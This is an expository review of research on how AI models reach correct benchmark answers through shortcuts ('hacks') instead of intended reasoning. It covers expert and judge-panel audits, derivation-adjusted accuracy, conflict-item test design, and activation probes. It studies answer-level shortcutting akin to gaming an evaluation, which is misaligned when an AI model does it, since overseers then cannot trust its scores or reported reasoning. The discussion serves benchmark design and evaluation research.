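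Ren and colleagues' main mathematics example is less convincing. The problem is to find the six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. The model took the sixth root, about 200,162, looked for primes between 200,130 and 200,200, and multiplied sequences of them until the product matched. They call this a hack because the model used a numerical search instead of the number theory they expected.

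But the search does prove its answer. A whole number has only one factorisation into primes, so no other six primes can have this product. The search also works on every problem of this kind, because the sixth root of the product must lie between the smallest and largest of the six primes, which leaves at most five sequences to check. It is therefore a systematic procedure, even if the problem's author intended a different one.

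### Derivation-adjusted accuracy

Ren and colleagues had 21 experts with PhDs label 300 solutions as hacked or clean, about 100 each in mathematics, physics and chemistry. The solutions came from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The experts labeled 35.2% as hacked, but this figure doesn't measure how common hacking is, because the researchers deliberately included many suspicious solutions.

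The researchers used some of these labels to tune a panel of three language models, which then judged 3,528 solutions from 11 models by majority vote. No model judged its own work, and the panel did not see the reference answers. From its verdicts they calculated derivation-adjusted accuracy (DAA), which gives credit only for answers that are both correct and clean:

DAA = average of *C* × (1 − *H*)

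Here *C* is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 otherwise, and *H* is 1 if the panel flags the solution as a hack and 0 otherwise. For example, GPT-5.5 got 48.1% of the problems right, and the panel flagged 21.0% of those answers, so its DAA is 48.1% × (1 − 0.21) = 38.0%.

| Model | Accuracy | Share of correct answers flagged | DAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1% | 21.0% | 38.0% |
| Kimi-K3 | 46.9% | 11.0% | 41.7% |
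| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.0% | 8.2% | 40.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.0% | 23.7% | 26.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.1% | 44.1% | 5.7% |

GPT-5.5 has the highest accuracy of the 11 models, but Kimi-K3 and Gemini score higher on DAA. The share of correct answers flagged ranges from 8.2% for Gemini to 44.1% for GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 had so few correct answers, however, that hacks added only 4.4 points to its accuracy, compared with 3.6 to Gemini's. With roughly 320 solutions per model, each of these gains represents only about a dozen answers.

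Hacking was also more common on harder problems. The panel flagged 2.2% of solutions on textbook problems, 28.3% on competition problems and 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of very difficult expert-written questions. These percentages don't measure how much hacking inflates scores, because they include solutions with wrong answers. Only about 7% of GPT-4.1's hacks produced a correct answer, compared with about 46% of GPT-5.5's. Weaker models account for part of the increase on harder problems. With only the strongest version from each family, the rates are 2.2%, 16.1% and 26.3%.

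Difficulty alone doesn't explain the rate, which was 42% on HLE's mathematics questions but 16% on PHYBench, though both are among the hardest tests in the study. Ren and colleagues suggest that whole numbers and names are easier to guess and check than formulas.

They also compared successive versions of the same models. The rate fell from 49.5% in GPT-5.1 to 37.0% in GPT-5.4, and from 50.3% in Claude Opus 4.5 to 20.4% in Opus 4.7, but rose to 35.2% in Opus 4.8. These are separate releases, so the trend is only weak evidence of how the rate changes between checkpoints of one training run.

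### How far to trust the panel

The panel agreed with the experts on 75.4% of the labelled solutions. Calling every solution clean would have matched the experts on about 65%. The panel flagged 63 of the 103 solutions that the experts had identified as hacks (61%) and 32 of the 190 clean ones (17%), so about a third of its flags were mistaken by the experts' standard.

Ren and colleagues describe their rates as lower bounds because the panel missed more hacks than it wrongly flagged, 40 against 32. But that balance depends on how common hacks are. If the true share is *p*, a panel with these error rates would flag

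0.61*p* + 0.17(1 − *p*)

of all solutions, which is more than *p* whenever *p* is below about 30%. If 10% of solutions were hacked, for example, the panel would flag 21%. The error rates probably vary with difficulty, since the panel flagged only 2.2% of textbook solutions.

A separate correction gives better support for an undercount. In physics, an earlier automatic judge had flagged about 13% of the solutions from the three strongest models. The experts confirmed 54% of its flags and found hacks in 17% of the solutions it had passed, which implies a true rate of

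0.54 × 13% + 0.17 × 87% ≈ 22%

The corrected rate is higher in mathematics and chemistry too. But the correction covers right and wrong answers together, so the table's flagged shares of correct answers could still be too high or too low.

Only one expert labelled each solution, so the study can't show how often two experts would agree. Other mathematicians might well have accepted the prime search. The experts and the panel judged only the written solutions, and a model may have worked out a step without writing it down.

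### Instructions against shortcuts

If models can solve the problems they hack, they should solve them properly when told to. Ren and colleagues tested this with several instructions that discouraged shortcuts and let the model decline a problem. The strictest one required the model to name its method in advance, mark each key step as derived or guessed, and decline if it had guessed any of them.

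In the paper's headline result, on a set of hard mathematics problems, accuracy fell from 50.6% to 37.3%, while the share of answers that were both correct and clean fell from 41.2% to 35.2%. Of the 13.3 points lost, 7.3 came from hacked answers and 6 from clean ones. The paper's detailed tables give different figures for mathematics, with accuracy falling from 52.8% to 44.0% and DAA only from 41.8% to 40.6%. Across all three subjects, accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3% and DAA from 34.7% to 31.3%, and the models declined 22.5% of the problems.

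Ren and colleagues conclude that the hacked answers reflected little real ability, because otherwise DAA should have risen. But the strictest instruction also made models decline problems they could solve. In physics, where the panel had flagged few correct answers, DAA fell from 26.7% to 20.9%.

A milder instruction allowed a search if searching was the intended method and the model showed that it had covered every case. Across the three subjects, this cut the hacking rate from 22.3% to 12.6%, while accuracy fell by less than 2 points and DAA hardly changed. The larger drop in accuracy under the strictest instruction therefore partly reflects caution.

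### Shortcuts as a skill

*SenseMath* (Zhuang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats well-chosen shortcuts as a sign of number sense, a skill that schools try to teach. A person with number sense might calculate 98 × 34 as 100 × 34 − 2 × 34 = 3,332. The benchmark has 4,800 multiple-choice items in matched versions where a shortcut works well, helps a little or doesn't help.

The researchers tested five models, most of them small. On eight-digit problems with a good shortcut, GPT-4.1-mini answered 80% correctly when told to work step by step and 95% when told to rely on number sense and easy calculations. A shortcut can be more reliable because a long calculation has more places to go wrong.

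The same encouragement hurt Qwen3-8B on four-digit problems with no useful shortcut, where its accuracy fell from 65% to 53%. It used shortcuts on 88% of these problems, about as often as on problems where one worked well. (GPT-4.1-mini decided what counted as a shortcut, and a human annotator applied the label more generously.)

Models were also bad at identifying when a shortcut would help. GPT-4o-mini answered yes for every problem when asked whether mental arithmetic or a clever observation would be much faster than calculating step by step. Not all of these answers are clearly mistaken. One of the example problems that supposedly has no shortcut is 47 × 40, which many people would solve by working out 47 × 4 and adding a zero.

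SenseMath groups exact methods with ones that can give wrong answers. Rewriting 98 × 34 as (100 − 2) × 34 is exact, and the same rule works for all numbers. Applied to 47 × 40, it gives (100 − 53) × 40, which is correct but no easier to calculate, so using this shortcut in the wrong place wastes time but doesn't reduce accuracy. Rounding 98 to 100 gives 3,400, which is wrong and helps only if the answer options are far enough apart. Another of the benchmark's shortcuts is to choose 1,120 for 70 × 16 because no other option ends in 0. This is a valid deduction if the solver has checked the other options, but a solver who picks the first option ending in 0 is using a heuristic.

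An efficient method is valid if it works on every item of its kind, or if the solver checks that it applies to the item at hand. By this standard, the prime search is valid, but recalling a salt and checking only that one is unreliable. Ren and colleagues' definition is stricter because it can also exclude a valid method that avoids the skill being tested. That makes sense if the score is supposed to measure the skill, since a pupil with a calculator can get every product right without knowing how to multiply.

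The same dispute arises with FrontierMath, a benchmark of extremely difficult mathematics. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* describes a problem from the hardest tier that no model had solved before. GPT-5.4 Pro appeared to have found a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the intended work. Epoch, a research group that runs the benchmark, counted the problem as solved, in line with the rule in its *FrontierMath Tier 4* that models may look up papers. Ren and colleagues' panel might have flagged the solution, because it was instructed not to accept citing an equation from a paper in place of deriving it. Finding the right paper is a useful research skill, but the result is weaker evidence that the model could have done the mathematics itself.

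### Right answers with faulty arguments

An audit can avoid much of this dispute by checking only whether the written argument is sound. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) looked for the first false step in each of 237 solutions by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to HLE physics questions. Trying an approach and abandoning it didn't count as an error. Of the 154 solutions with a correct answer, 24 (16%) contained a false step.

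This figure doesn't measure how often models use heuristics, because a model can follow a proper procedure and make a slip that doesn't affect the answer, while a sound search would pass the audit. The labels are uncertain too. Physicists checked 174 of the solutions, and two language models reviewed all of them. The two reviews agreed on whether a solution contained an error 79% of the time, and the lead author had to settle 16 of the 24 cases.

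Yeadon and colleagues also found that the official answer was wrong or unphysical for 16 of the 99 questions they examined closely. They corrected the answers to the questions they kept. Without such corrections, an audit of answers marked correct can leave out sound solutions and include unsound ones that match a wrong answer key.

For *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) asked former mathematics olympiad competitors to check the proofs behind models' correct answers to competition problems. Requiring a valid proof had very different effects on models with similar scores, lowering the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by 8% and that of OpenAI's o3 by almost 30%. Pairs of judges agreed on 90.4% of the proofs they both graded, so disagreement between judges is unlikely to explain the gap. But an incomplete proof may also reflect a habit of leaving out steps.

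Correct answers sometimes come with sounder reasoning than this, even when training rewards only the answer. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) examined 1,768 correct solutions to logic problems from a model trained this way. It found that 94.6% of the steps were valid and that the final answer followed from earlier steps in 89.4% of solutions.

The evidence on model size is mixed. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports that the gap between correct answers and correct reasoning shrinks in the largest and best models, but it cites earlier work in which the gap grew with size.

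### A drop in scores on social reasoning

Shortcuts may also inflate scores on theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe, want or feel. In *Social-R1*, Wu, Lei and colleagues (2026) introduced ToMBench-Hard, a set of 800 multiple-choice questions written to defeat shortcuts such as matching words in the question to words in the options. DeepSeek-R1, o3 and GPT-5 scored 87% to 88% on an existing test, ToM-RL, but only 56% to 61% on ToMBench-Hard. Wu and colleagues call this the "shortcut illusion" and attribute the high ToM-RL scores to template matching.

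Some of the new questions are conflict items. In one, Mary and Mike see a hammer on top of a transparent box. Mike leaves, and Mary puts the hammer inside. The model has to answer where Mary will think Mike believes the hammer is when he returns. In the classic version of this puzzle, the absent person still believes the object is where it was. Here the correct answer is "in the box", because Mike can see into it. A model that had learned the classic pattern would answer "on the box".

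But the drop in scores doesn't show how often this happens, because the two tests contain different stories and questions. The new questions could require more inferences or be less clear. People scored 89% on ToMBench-Hard, so most of the questions are answerable, but questions that are easy for people can still be hard for a model that isn't using a shortcut. Wu and colleagues give no human score for ToM-RL, so we also can't tell how much harder people find the new test.

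Some of the answer keys are doubtful as well. In one story, Isabella loves rainforests and wildlife, while her mother prefers museums and historic districts. Isabella invites Ethan on a trip, and the story does not mention what he likes. The official answer is a museum tour. DeepSeek-R1 chose a rainforest trek, which seems at least as reasonable, but the researchers counted it as wrong.

Better evidence comes from a smaller check in which people graded the reasoning in 80 examples from eight benchmarks. One version of Qwen3-8B, trained with rewards for correct answers only, often scored higher on final answers than on the steps leading up to them. This suggests that some of its correct answers did not depend on sound social reasoning, but it doesn't explain the difference between the two tests. For that, the researchers would need matched questions, such as the hammer story with an opaque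 box. A model that answered "on the box" in both versions would be following the old pattern, while one that failed equally often on both would more likely have trouble with the stories themselves.

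## Test items that separate a heuristic from a procedure

Expert audits are laborious and reveal little about a checkpoint that answers without writing out any steps. It takes less work to include conflict items in the test and see which answer the model gives. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) did this in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Their test set is called HANS, and the method below adapts theirs.

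### Conflict items in HANS

If "The judge was paid by the actor" is true, it follows that "The actor paid the judge". A model can work this out from the grammar, or it can use the rule that a sentence follows whenever all its words appear in the first one. If the first sentence is instead "The actor was paid by the judge", the rule still gives "yes", but the right answer is "no".

McCoy and colleagues tested the word-overlap rule and two narrower ones. Before writing any test items, they checked how well the rules worked on MNLI, the models' training dataset. Where the word-overlap rule applied, 2,158 examples supported it and 261 contradicted it, so it was right 89% of the time. In 133 of the 261 exceptions, only the first sentence contained a negation, as in "I don't care" and "I care", so a model could learn to treat those as a special case and keep the rule for everything else.

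For each rule, the researchers wrote five templates for agreement items and five for conflict items, then generated 1,000 examples from each template. They chose words that made every sentence plausible, because a model could reject "The book read the student" without comparing it with the premise. They also used only verbs that appear in MNLI at least 50 times in each construction they needed, so that unfamiliar grammar couldn't explain a failure.

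All four models tested, including BERT, got nearly all the agreement items right. Their accuracy on conflict items was mostly below 10%, although guessing would give 50%. The answer to every agreement item is "yes" and the answer to every conflict item is "no", so a model that always answered "yes" would produce the same result. The models' high scores on MNLI show that they didn't do this in general.

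Accuracy also varied between templates, which the averages don't show. BERT got 39% right on items such as "The actor and the doctor saw the artist", from which it doesn't follow that "The actor saw the doctor". It got 0% right when the second sentence swapped the subject and object of the first. A designer who had used only one of these templates would have judged BERT differently.

### A design for a three-step task

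For a benchmark that a team will run on checkpoints, the method has five steps:

1. List the cheapest rules that could answer the items.
2. Calculate the ceiling of each rule on the planned mix of items.
3. Write conflict items for each rule.
4. Report the scores on agreement and conflict items separately.
5. Repeat the test at every checkpoint, with the same items and the same prompt.

In one example, Peggy has 9 apples, Walter has 2 more than Peggy, Judy has 3 more than Walter, Tom has 4 more than Judy, and the question is how many Tom has. The answer takes three steps (11, 14, 18), but at least two simpler rules also give 18. One is the add-everything rule, and another is the keyword rule, which adds a number after "more" and subtracts it after "fewer". The keyword rule solves every problem in which each sentence starts with the person whose number is still unknown. It becomes a heuristic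 once some sentences start with the person whose number is already known.

A designer can separate both rules from the procedure by changing only the sentence about Judy:

| Version | Sentence | Right answer | Add everything | Follow the keywords |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Judy has 3 more than Walter | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| B | Judy has 3 fewer than Walter | 12 | 18 | 12 |
| C | Walter has 3 more than Judy | 12 | 18 | 18 |
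| D | Walter has 3 fewer than Judy | 18 | 18 | 12 |

All four versions use the same names and numbers, so these can't explain a difference in scores. Version A is an agreement item for both rules, and version C is a conflict item for both. Versions B and D show which of the two rules a model uses.

As with Nim, the mix of versions determines the highest score a heuristic can reach. With 80 items of version A and 20 of version C, either heuristic scores 80% overall and 0% on the conflict items. With 25 items of each version, either heuristic scores 50%. The uneven mix is closer to an ordinary benchmark, but the even mix makes it harder for a heuristic to score well.

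Finding the rules is the hardest part, since a designer can calculate a ceiling only for a rule on the list. To extend the list, the designer can hide part of each question and see how often a model still answers correctly, or read the solutions that earlier models wrote.

Some subjects don't allow such edits. For example, no one-word change to "the birthplace of X's mother" makes the shortcut fail while keeping the facts true. A designer can instead remove items on which the shortcut and the procedure give the same answer, as Yang, Kassner and colleagues did with their co-occurrence filter.

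### Scores below chance and at chance

Suppose that each item in the 80/20 test offers two options, 12 and 18. Different kinds of model would then have these expected scores:

| Model | 80 agreement items | 20 conflict items | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always uses a heuristic | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| Uses the procedure and is right 80% of the time | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Guesses | 50% | 50% | 50% |
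| Uses the heuristic half of the time and the procedure, without error, otherwise | 100% | 50% | 90% |

On items with two options, a model that guesses is right half of the time. A score far below 50% is therefore evidence that the model is following a systematic rule that leads it to the wrong option. A score of 50% could come from guessing or from a mixture of heuristic and procedure. The agreement items, on which the heuristic and the procedure give the same answer, help to distinguish these cases because a guessing model also fails half of them.

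However, a score below chance doesn't identify which rule the model used. In this test, a model that always picked the larger option would get the same score as one that added everything up, with the same pattern of right and wrong answers on versions B and D. Asking for a number instead of offering options makes it much less likely that another rule produces the same answers. The designer can then count how often a wrong answer to a conflict item exactly matches the heuristic's answer.

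The number of conflict items determines how precise the score is. If the true rate of correct answers is *p* and there are *n* independent items, the standard error is

√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

At a true accuracy of 50%, the standard error is about 11 percentage points with 20 conflict items and 2.5 points with 400. Twenty items are enough to distinguish a pure heuristic from guessing, since the heuristic gets them all wrong and a guesser has only about a one-in-a-million chance of doing so. But twenty are too few to track gradual change, because a rise from 50% to 60% between two checkpoints could easily be noise.

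Testing many checkpoints also makes a misleading result more likely. A guesser has about a 2% chance of getting five or fewer of the 20 items right, so over 50 checkpoints, with new guesses each time, this should happen about once. Using 400 items helps less than the formula suggests if they all come from a few templates. BERT's scores of 39% and 0% came from templates with 1,000 examples each, and more examples from either one would not have shown how much the score varies between templates.

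### A shortcut that the designer missed

Even someone who designs a task from scratch can overlook a rule. In *The Kinetics of Training*, Dong (2026) trained small transformers on sequences of numbers from 0 to 63. At some positions, the next number was the sum of the previous *K* numbers, modulo 64. A larger *K* was supposed to make the task harder, because the model would have to combine more numbers.

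Suppose that *K* is 3 and the sequence starts 5, 2, 4. If the next two numbers are both sums, they are 11 and 17. A model can get 17 by adding 2, 4 and 11, but it can also double 11 and subtract 5. In general,

next number = 2 × previous number − number *K* + 1 places before the next one

with the same remainder rule. This shortcut uses two numbers however large *K* is. It works only if the previous number was also a sum. If the sequence is 5, 2, 4, 9, for example, the right answer is 15 and the shortcut gives 13.

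Dong therefore separately scored the positions where the shortcut fails. When *K* was 2, accuracy there was 94% as high as at the other positions, so the model had learned to add. When *K* was 3 or 4, accuracy at those positions was only 6.0% and 1.5%, respectively. Guessing among the 64 possible answers would give 1.6%, but these models got about half of the other positions right, so they weren't guessing. Since a score can't fall far below 1.6%, comparing the two kinds of position matters more than comparing either with chance.

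Dong had to withdraw an estimate of how much each additional number slows learning, because it compared a model that added with models that used a shortcut. Unintended shortcuts had also spoiled two earlier tasks. One amounted to copying a single token, and models solved the other by following repeating cycles.

Dong advises looking for equations that connect neighbouring answers, testing positions where the shortcut and the intended solution disagree, and reporting both scores. It is better still to use a task for which no shortcut of this kind can exist. In one such task, the model answers questions about whether the number of ones among certain random bits is odd or even, and gaps between the questions keep the answers independent. Benchmarks in ordinary language can rarely be proven free of such shortcuts.

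### Curves for each type of item

A study of grammar shows most clearly why it is useful to repeat the test at every checkpoint. In *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics*, Michaelov and Arnett (2025) tested whether models prefer the correct verb in sentences such as "The athlete near the bikes is", where the subject is singular but the noun nearest the verb is plural. They used small Pythia models, with 14 million to 410 million parameters, and ten training runs of each size.

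There are six types of sentence, and two simple rules each get some of them right:

| Sentence | Always "is" | Match the nearest noun | Match the subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| The athlete is | Right | Right | Right |
| The athletes are | Wrong | Right | Right |
| The athlete near the bike is | Right | Right | Right |
| The athlete near the bikes is | Right | Wrong | Right |
| The athletes near the bike are | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
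| The athletes near the bikes are | Wrong | Right | Right |
| **Average** | **50%** | **67%** | **100%** |

A model that switched completely from the first rule to the second would go from 0% to 100% on two types of sentence and from 100% to 0% on another, so its average would rise by only 17 points.

The real curves followed this order, though less cleanly. At first, the models nearly always favoured "is", the more common word. Between about steps 128 and 512, accuracy rose sharply on plural sentences whose nearest noun was also plural, and fell sharply on sentences like "The athlete near the bikes is". All six types then improved. The average across all types hardly rose until between steps 256 and 512, after the models' behaviour had begun to change. With other verbs, the models initially favoured the plural because forms such as "admire" are more common than "admires".

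This is a much simpler task than multi-step reasoning, and Michaelov and Arnett describe their analysis as exploratory. They leave open whether the second stage depends on the preceding word alone or on a growing ability to use context. But they did not need access to the models' activations, only a set of items in which each type has a known relation to each rule. They expect such item types to be harder to devise outside grammar, where there is less theory to draw on.

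### Longer chains

Many benchmarks test for systematic reasoning by adding steps to problems. This exposes rules that work only at one length, such as a memorised layout for three-step solutions, but not rules that work at every length, such as adding everything up or Dong's two-number shortcut.

A heuristic's score can also fall on longer chains for reasons other than length. Suppose each comparison in the apple problems has a one-in-four chance of being "fewer". Then 42% of three-step problems contain no "fewer", but only 18% of six-step problems do. The add-everything rule's accuracy drops from 42% to 18% entirely because the longer test has a larger share of conflict items. To measure the effect of length, a designer has to keep that share the same.

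A model with a sound procedure will also lose points on longer chains, because each extra step is another chance to make a mistake. If accuracy falls faster than these mistakes would explain, the model may be using a heuristic, but it may also have too few layers to complete the chain without writing out its steps.

In Dong's experiments, the effect of chain length (*K*) on learning time was more informative than its effect on accuracy would have been. The typical model took 300 steps to learn the task when *K* was 2 and 1,738 when *K* was 3, but only 1,175, 938 and 962 when *K* was 4, 5 and 6. If the models had been adding more numbers as *K* grew, learning should have kept getting slower. A team with frequent checkpoints could look for the same sign in its own runs by checking whether skills that should be harder appear no later than easier ones.

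### New names and numbers

Another common test changes a problem's details but keeps its structure. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh and colleagues turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and generated 50 variants of each. *LPDS* (2026) describes the templates as specifying the solution procedure and treating names, numbers and other details as parameters. *GSM-Symbolic* reported consistent drops in accuracy across 25 models and concluded that the models' ability to reason logically was limited.

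Such variants detect memorised answers and rules that depend on the exact wording or numbers of a published question. They don't detect the add-everything rule when a template contains only "more", because every variant is then an agreement item, regardless of its names and numbers. A stable score across these variants is therefore weak evidence that a model uses a procedure.

A drop in the score can be misleading too. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the main experiment with 20 of the original open models, using a statistical model that accounts for dependence among the 50 variants of a question. Only eight models showed a statistically significant change.

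Długosz and colleagues also found that the variants contain larger numbers than the original questions. They measured this by adding the base-10 logarithms of the numbers in each question. The total is 1.3 for a question with the numbers 5, 2 and 2, and 4.3 for one with 50, 20 and 20. When they controlled for this measure, half of the remaining significant drops were no longer significant.

A model can follow the right steps and still lose points because larger numbers make each calculation less reliable. If its accuracy per step falls from 92.8% to 90%, its score on three-step problems falls from 80% to 73%. To check for this, Długosz and colleagues asked the models to write a short program, so that a computer did the arithmetic. For one small model, phi-2, the drop was significant with the two prompts that asked for a solution in ordinary language but not with the two that asked for code,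 which suggests that arithmetic errors caused it. A designer could run a similar check on the apple problems by asking for the expression 9 + 2 − 3 + 4 instead of the total.

These results weaken the original conclusion, but they don't show that the other 12 models had no drop, because a test based on 100 questions can easily miss a small effect. But the consistency across 25 models is weaker evidence than 25 independent results would be, because all the models answered the same questions, with the same larger numbers.

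Small models still do worse on the variants. *From Implicit to Explicit* (2026) reports that three open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters scored 78% to 80% after training that emphasised the logical relationships in a problem, and 69% to 71% after ordinary training on worked solutions. All three scored lower on the variants than on GSM8K. The paper attributes the improvement to better understanding, but more accurate arithmetic would also raise the scores.

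Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, made seven kinds of change to the same 100 questions, at five levels each. Six leave the right answer unchanged: rewording, typing errors, new formatting, irrelevant sentences, extra background and conflicting instructions. The seventh makes the question unanswerable. For each kind, Golsefid looked for the lowest level at which a model's accuracy fell below 80% of its score on the original questions.

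The stronger models among the four did well on problems with rewording, typing errors or new formatting. This is evidence against rules that depend on exact wording, but not against the add-everything rule, which reformatting doesn't affect. GPT-4o-mini failed when the changes added context, while Gemini 2.5 Flash handled them. All four models failed when the problem came with conflicting instructions, such as a sentence telling them to ignore part of the task. These failures are weak evidence about reasoning ability, because a model that can solve the problem may obey the instruction instead.

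When a question had an impossible premise, the models also usually calculated an answer instead of pointing out the problem. These questions are conflict items for the rule "there is always something to calculate". But a model might detect the impossible premise and still calculate an answer because it treats the question as a request for a number, so Golsefid's result can't show whether the models failed to detect the problem.

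### Edits that reverse one cue

Changing "more" to "fewer" is a minimal edit. The two versions of the question are almost identical, so a model that gives the same answer to both has ignored the word that matters. This makes minimal edits the most specific of the tests discussed here, but they are also narrow. A model that follows keywords passes every time, and only the versions that swap Judy and Walter detect it.

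A model with a sound procedure can fail if the edit makes the question harder in some other way. "Walter has 3 more than Judy" takes some extra work, because it gives the known number in terms of the unknown one. A model that does this step unreliably would lose points on versions C and D, and so would a model that follows keywords, but their mistakes should differ. The keyword rule always gives 18 for version C and 12 for version D, whereas the unreliable model should sometimes get these right and sometimes make other errors.

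*BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) contains conflict items for rules of thumb about everyday life. For each of 20 categories, it specifies the tempting rule, the reason it fails and the reasoning that gives the right answer. One question asks whether to walk or drive to return a rental car to an agency across the street. The tempting rule is to walk short distances, but returning the car requires driving it there. GPT-4o scored 0% on the five questions of this type. The best model scored 80.3% on the whole test.

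Because the test has no matching agreement items, a score of 0% could also mean that GPT-4o would answer "walk" to every such question. A useful agreement item would be a question about *collecting* a rental car from across the street, where walking is correct. Each category also has only five questions, so one bad question can change its score by 20 percentage points.

Some of the official answers are debatable. Another question asks whether to walk or sail to a dock 100 metres along the shore to get a boat repaired. The official answer is to sail, but a careful person might walk over first to ask whether the dock has space, or might doubt that the boat is fit to sail. Tang reports no formal test on people, so it is hard to tell how many of the models' errors are answers a careful person might also give. No model ever gave the official answer to three of the questions, which could mean that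 the models share a heuristic or that those questions are unclear.

### The same question several times

A model that sometimes uses a heuristic and sometimes a procedure may answer the same question differently on different attempts. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 544 simple questions in families of four close variants. One question shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single attempt, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated attempts and variants.

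Much of this drop could happen without a heuristic. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are random, it will get four answers in a row right only 0.97⁴, or 89%, of the time. Visual perception also accounted for 73% of the remaining errors. A model that misreads the colour of a letter can fail even if it follows the right steps afterwards.

The failure rates are also specific to this set of questions. Kelly and colleagues based each family on a question that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four attempts. They screened the questions in May and June 2026, and Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports significant progress on the test over the following months.

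Consistency is a good measure of reliability, which Kelly and colleagues wanted to assess, but a heuristic can be perfectly reliable. A model that always adds the numbers would get every question right in a family made only of version A, however often it had to answer, but would always fail a family containing all four versions. Requiring consistency therefore helps detect a heuristic only if the family includes conflict items.

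Repeating each question is still useful when the score on conflict items is near 50%. A model that gets the same half of the items right every time may use a procedure for some types of question and a heuristic for others. A model that gets different items right each time is more likely to be guessing or switching between methods. In Tang's test, 39.7% of GPT-4o-mini's answers were correct, but it answered only 24% of the questions correctly on every attempt. Tang describes ten attempts per question, though the paper's total of 300 answers per model implies three.

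### What to report about the written steps

When a model writes out its reasoning, the test designer can check the reasoning as well as the answer. In their May 2026 guide, Nwadike and colleagues sort the evidence for a claim about reasoning into three levels. Level 0 includes only final-answer scores. Level 1 adds the written steps, and level 2 adds a check of whether those steps are valid.

The guide recommends two scores for level 2. The step validity rate is the average share of a solution's steps that pass the check, and the verified solution rate is the share of solutions in which every step passes. If two solutions have three steps each, and one is entirely valid while the other has one invalid step, the step validity rate is 83% and the verified solution rate is 50%.

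Both depend on what the checker tests. If a model answers version B by writing "9 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 18", a checker that tests only arithmetic will accept the step. To catch the error, a checker has to compare the step with the problem, in which Judy has fewer apples than Walter.

A valid written solution may not reflect how the model reached its answer, so Nwadike and colleagues also recommend changing a step and checking whether the answer changes as it should. For instance, if Walter's 11 is replaced with 12 in the written solution to version A, the model should then conclude that Tom has 19 apples. The intervention faithfulness rate is the average share of such changes that have the expected effect.

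Another of their recommendations could favour a heuristic. To see whether models use more steps on harder problems, they suggest measuring accuracy under several limits on the number of steps and averaging the results. Suppose the limits are one, two, three and four steps. A model that needs three steps and is then right 80% of the time would score 0%, 0%, 80% and 80%, an average of 40%. A model that adds everything up in one step and gets 80% of the items right would average 80%. The measure is therefore reliable only on conflict items, or together with a check of the steps.

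The guide recommends that benchmark builders publish a checker, a standard format for the steps and a program that generates new items, and that they require users to report step and token limits. New items protect against memorised answers, but a generator whose items never include "fewer" will keep producing agreement items. If the generator lets users choose between versions A, B, C and D, a team can generate a private set of conflict items before training starts and use it for the whole run.

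## Evidence from inside the model and its limits

To complete the sentence "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", a model can first work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall that the capital of Texas is Austin. It can also connect Dallas directly to Austin, which is the kind of shortcut the SOCRATES test excludes. The answer is the same either way, so it doesn't show which route the model took. A researcher with access to the model's activations can check them for a representation of Texas, the bridge entity.

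### What each route should look like

A transformer has separate activations for each token at each layer. The natural place to look for a representation of Texas is in the activations at "Dallas", the last word of the phrase "the state containing Dallas".

| Test | If the model goes through Texas | If it goes straight to Austin |
|---|---|---|
| Probe for the state | Finds Texas | May or may not find Texas |
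| Patch in California | Answer changes to Sacramento | Answer stays Austin |
| Ablate the step from Dallas to Texas | Model no longer answers Austin | Answer stays Austin |

Patching is the most specific of the three, because the model should give Sacramento only if it uses the inserted state. Ablation is less specific, since many kinds of damage can make an answer wrong.

A model can also use both routes at once. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found that Claude 3.5 Haiku used both two-step reasoning and a shortcut to complete the Dallas sentence. In such a model, patching in California might move only part of the probability from Austin to Sacramento. Researchers should therefore measure the probabilities as well as the final answer.

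### Finding the bridge entity

Pan and colleagues survey studies of this kind and describe a common pattern in which earlier layers identify the bridge entity and later layers use it. In *Hopping Too Late*, one of the main sources, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) tested six models on questions such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". They excluded questions that a model could still answer without the song's title or without the words "the performer of". They then compared questions that each model answered correctly with those it got wrong despite being able to recall both facts.

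The researchers copied the activations from the end of "the performer of Imagine" into another prompt instead of training a probe. The copied activations led the model to describe what they represented, and the researchers counted the bridge entity as found if the model described John Lennon.

| Model | Bridge found, correct answers | Bridge found, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 56% | 41% |
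| LLaMA 2 13B | 49% | 48% |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 46% | 46% |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 63% | 57% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 75% | 78% |
| Pythia 12B | 73% | 61% |

In half of the models, the bridge entity was about as easy to find for wrong answers as for correct ones. Pan and colleagues suggest that future benchmarks should check for internal signs of reasoning, such as a bridge entity in the middle layers. Such a check would be unreliable by itself. In LLaMA 3 8B, it would miss more than half of the correct answers and detect a bridge entity for nearly half of the wrong ones.

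Biran and colleagues suggest that models often fail because they work out the bridge entity too late, when the remaining layers no longer hold the second fact. To test this, they copied activations from a later layer into an earlier one so the model could process them again. This corrected 32% to 66% of the wrong answers. However, they counted an answer as corrected if any pair of layers worked, and a model with 32 layers has 496 such pairs, so some of the corrections may be due to chance.

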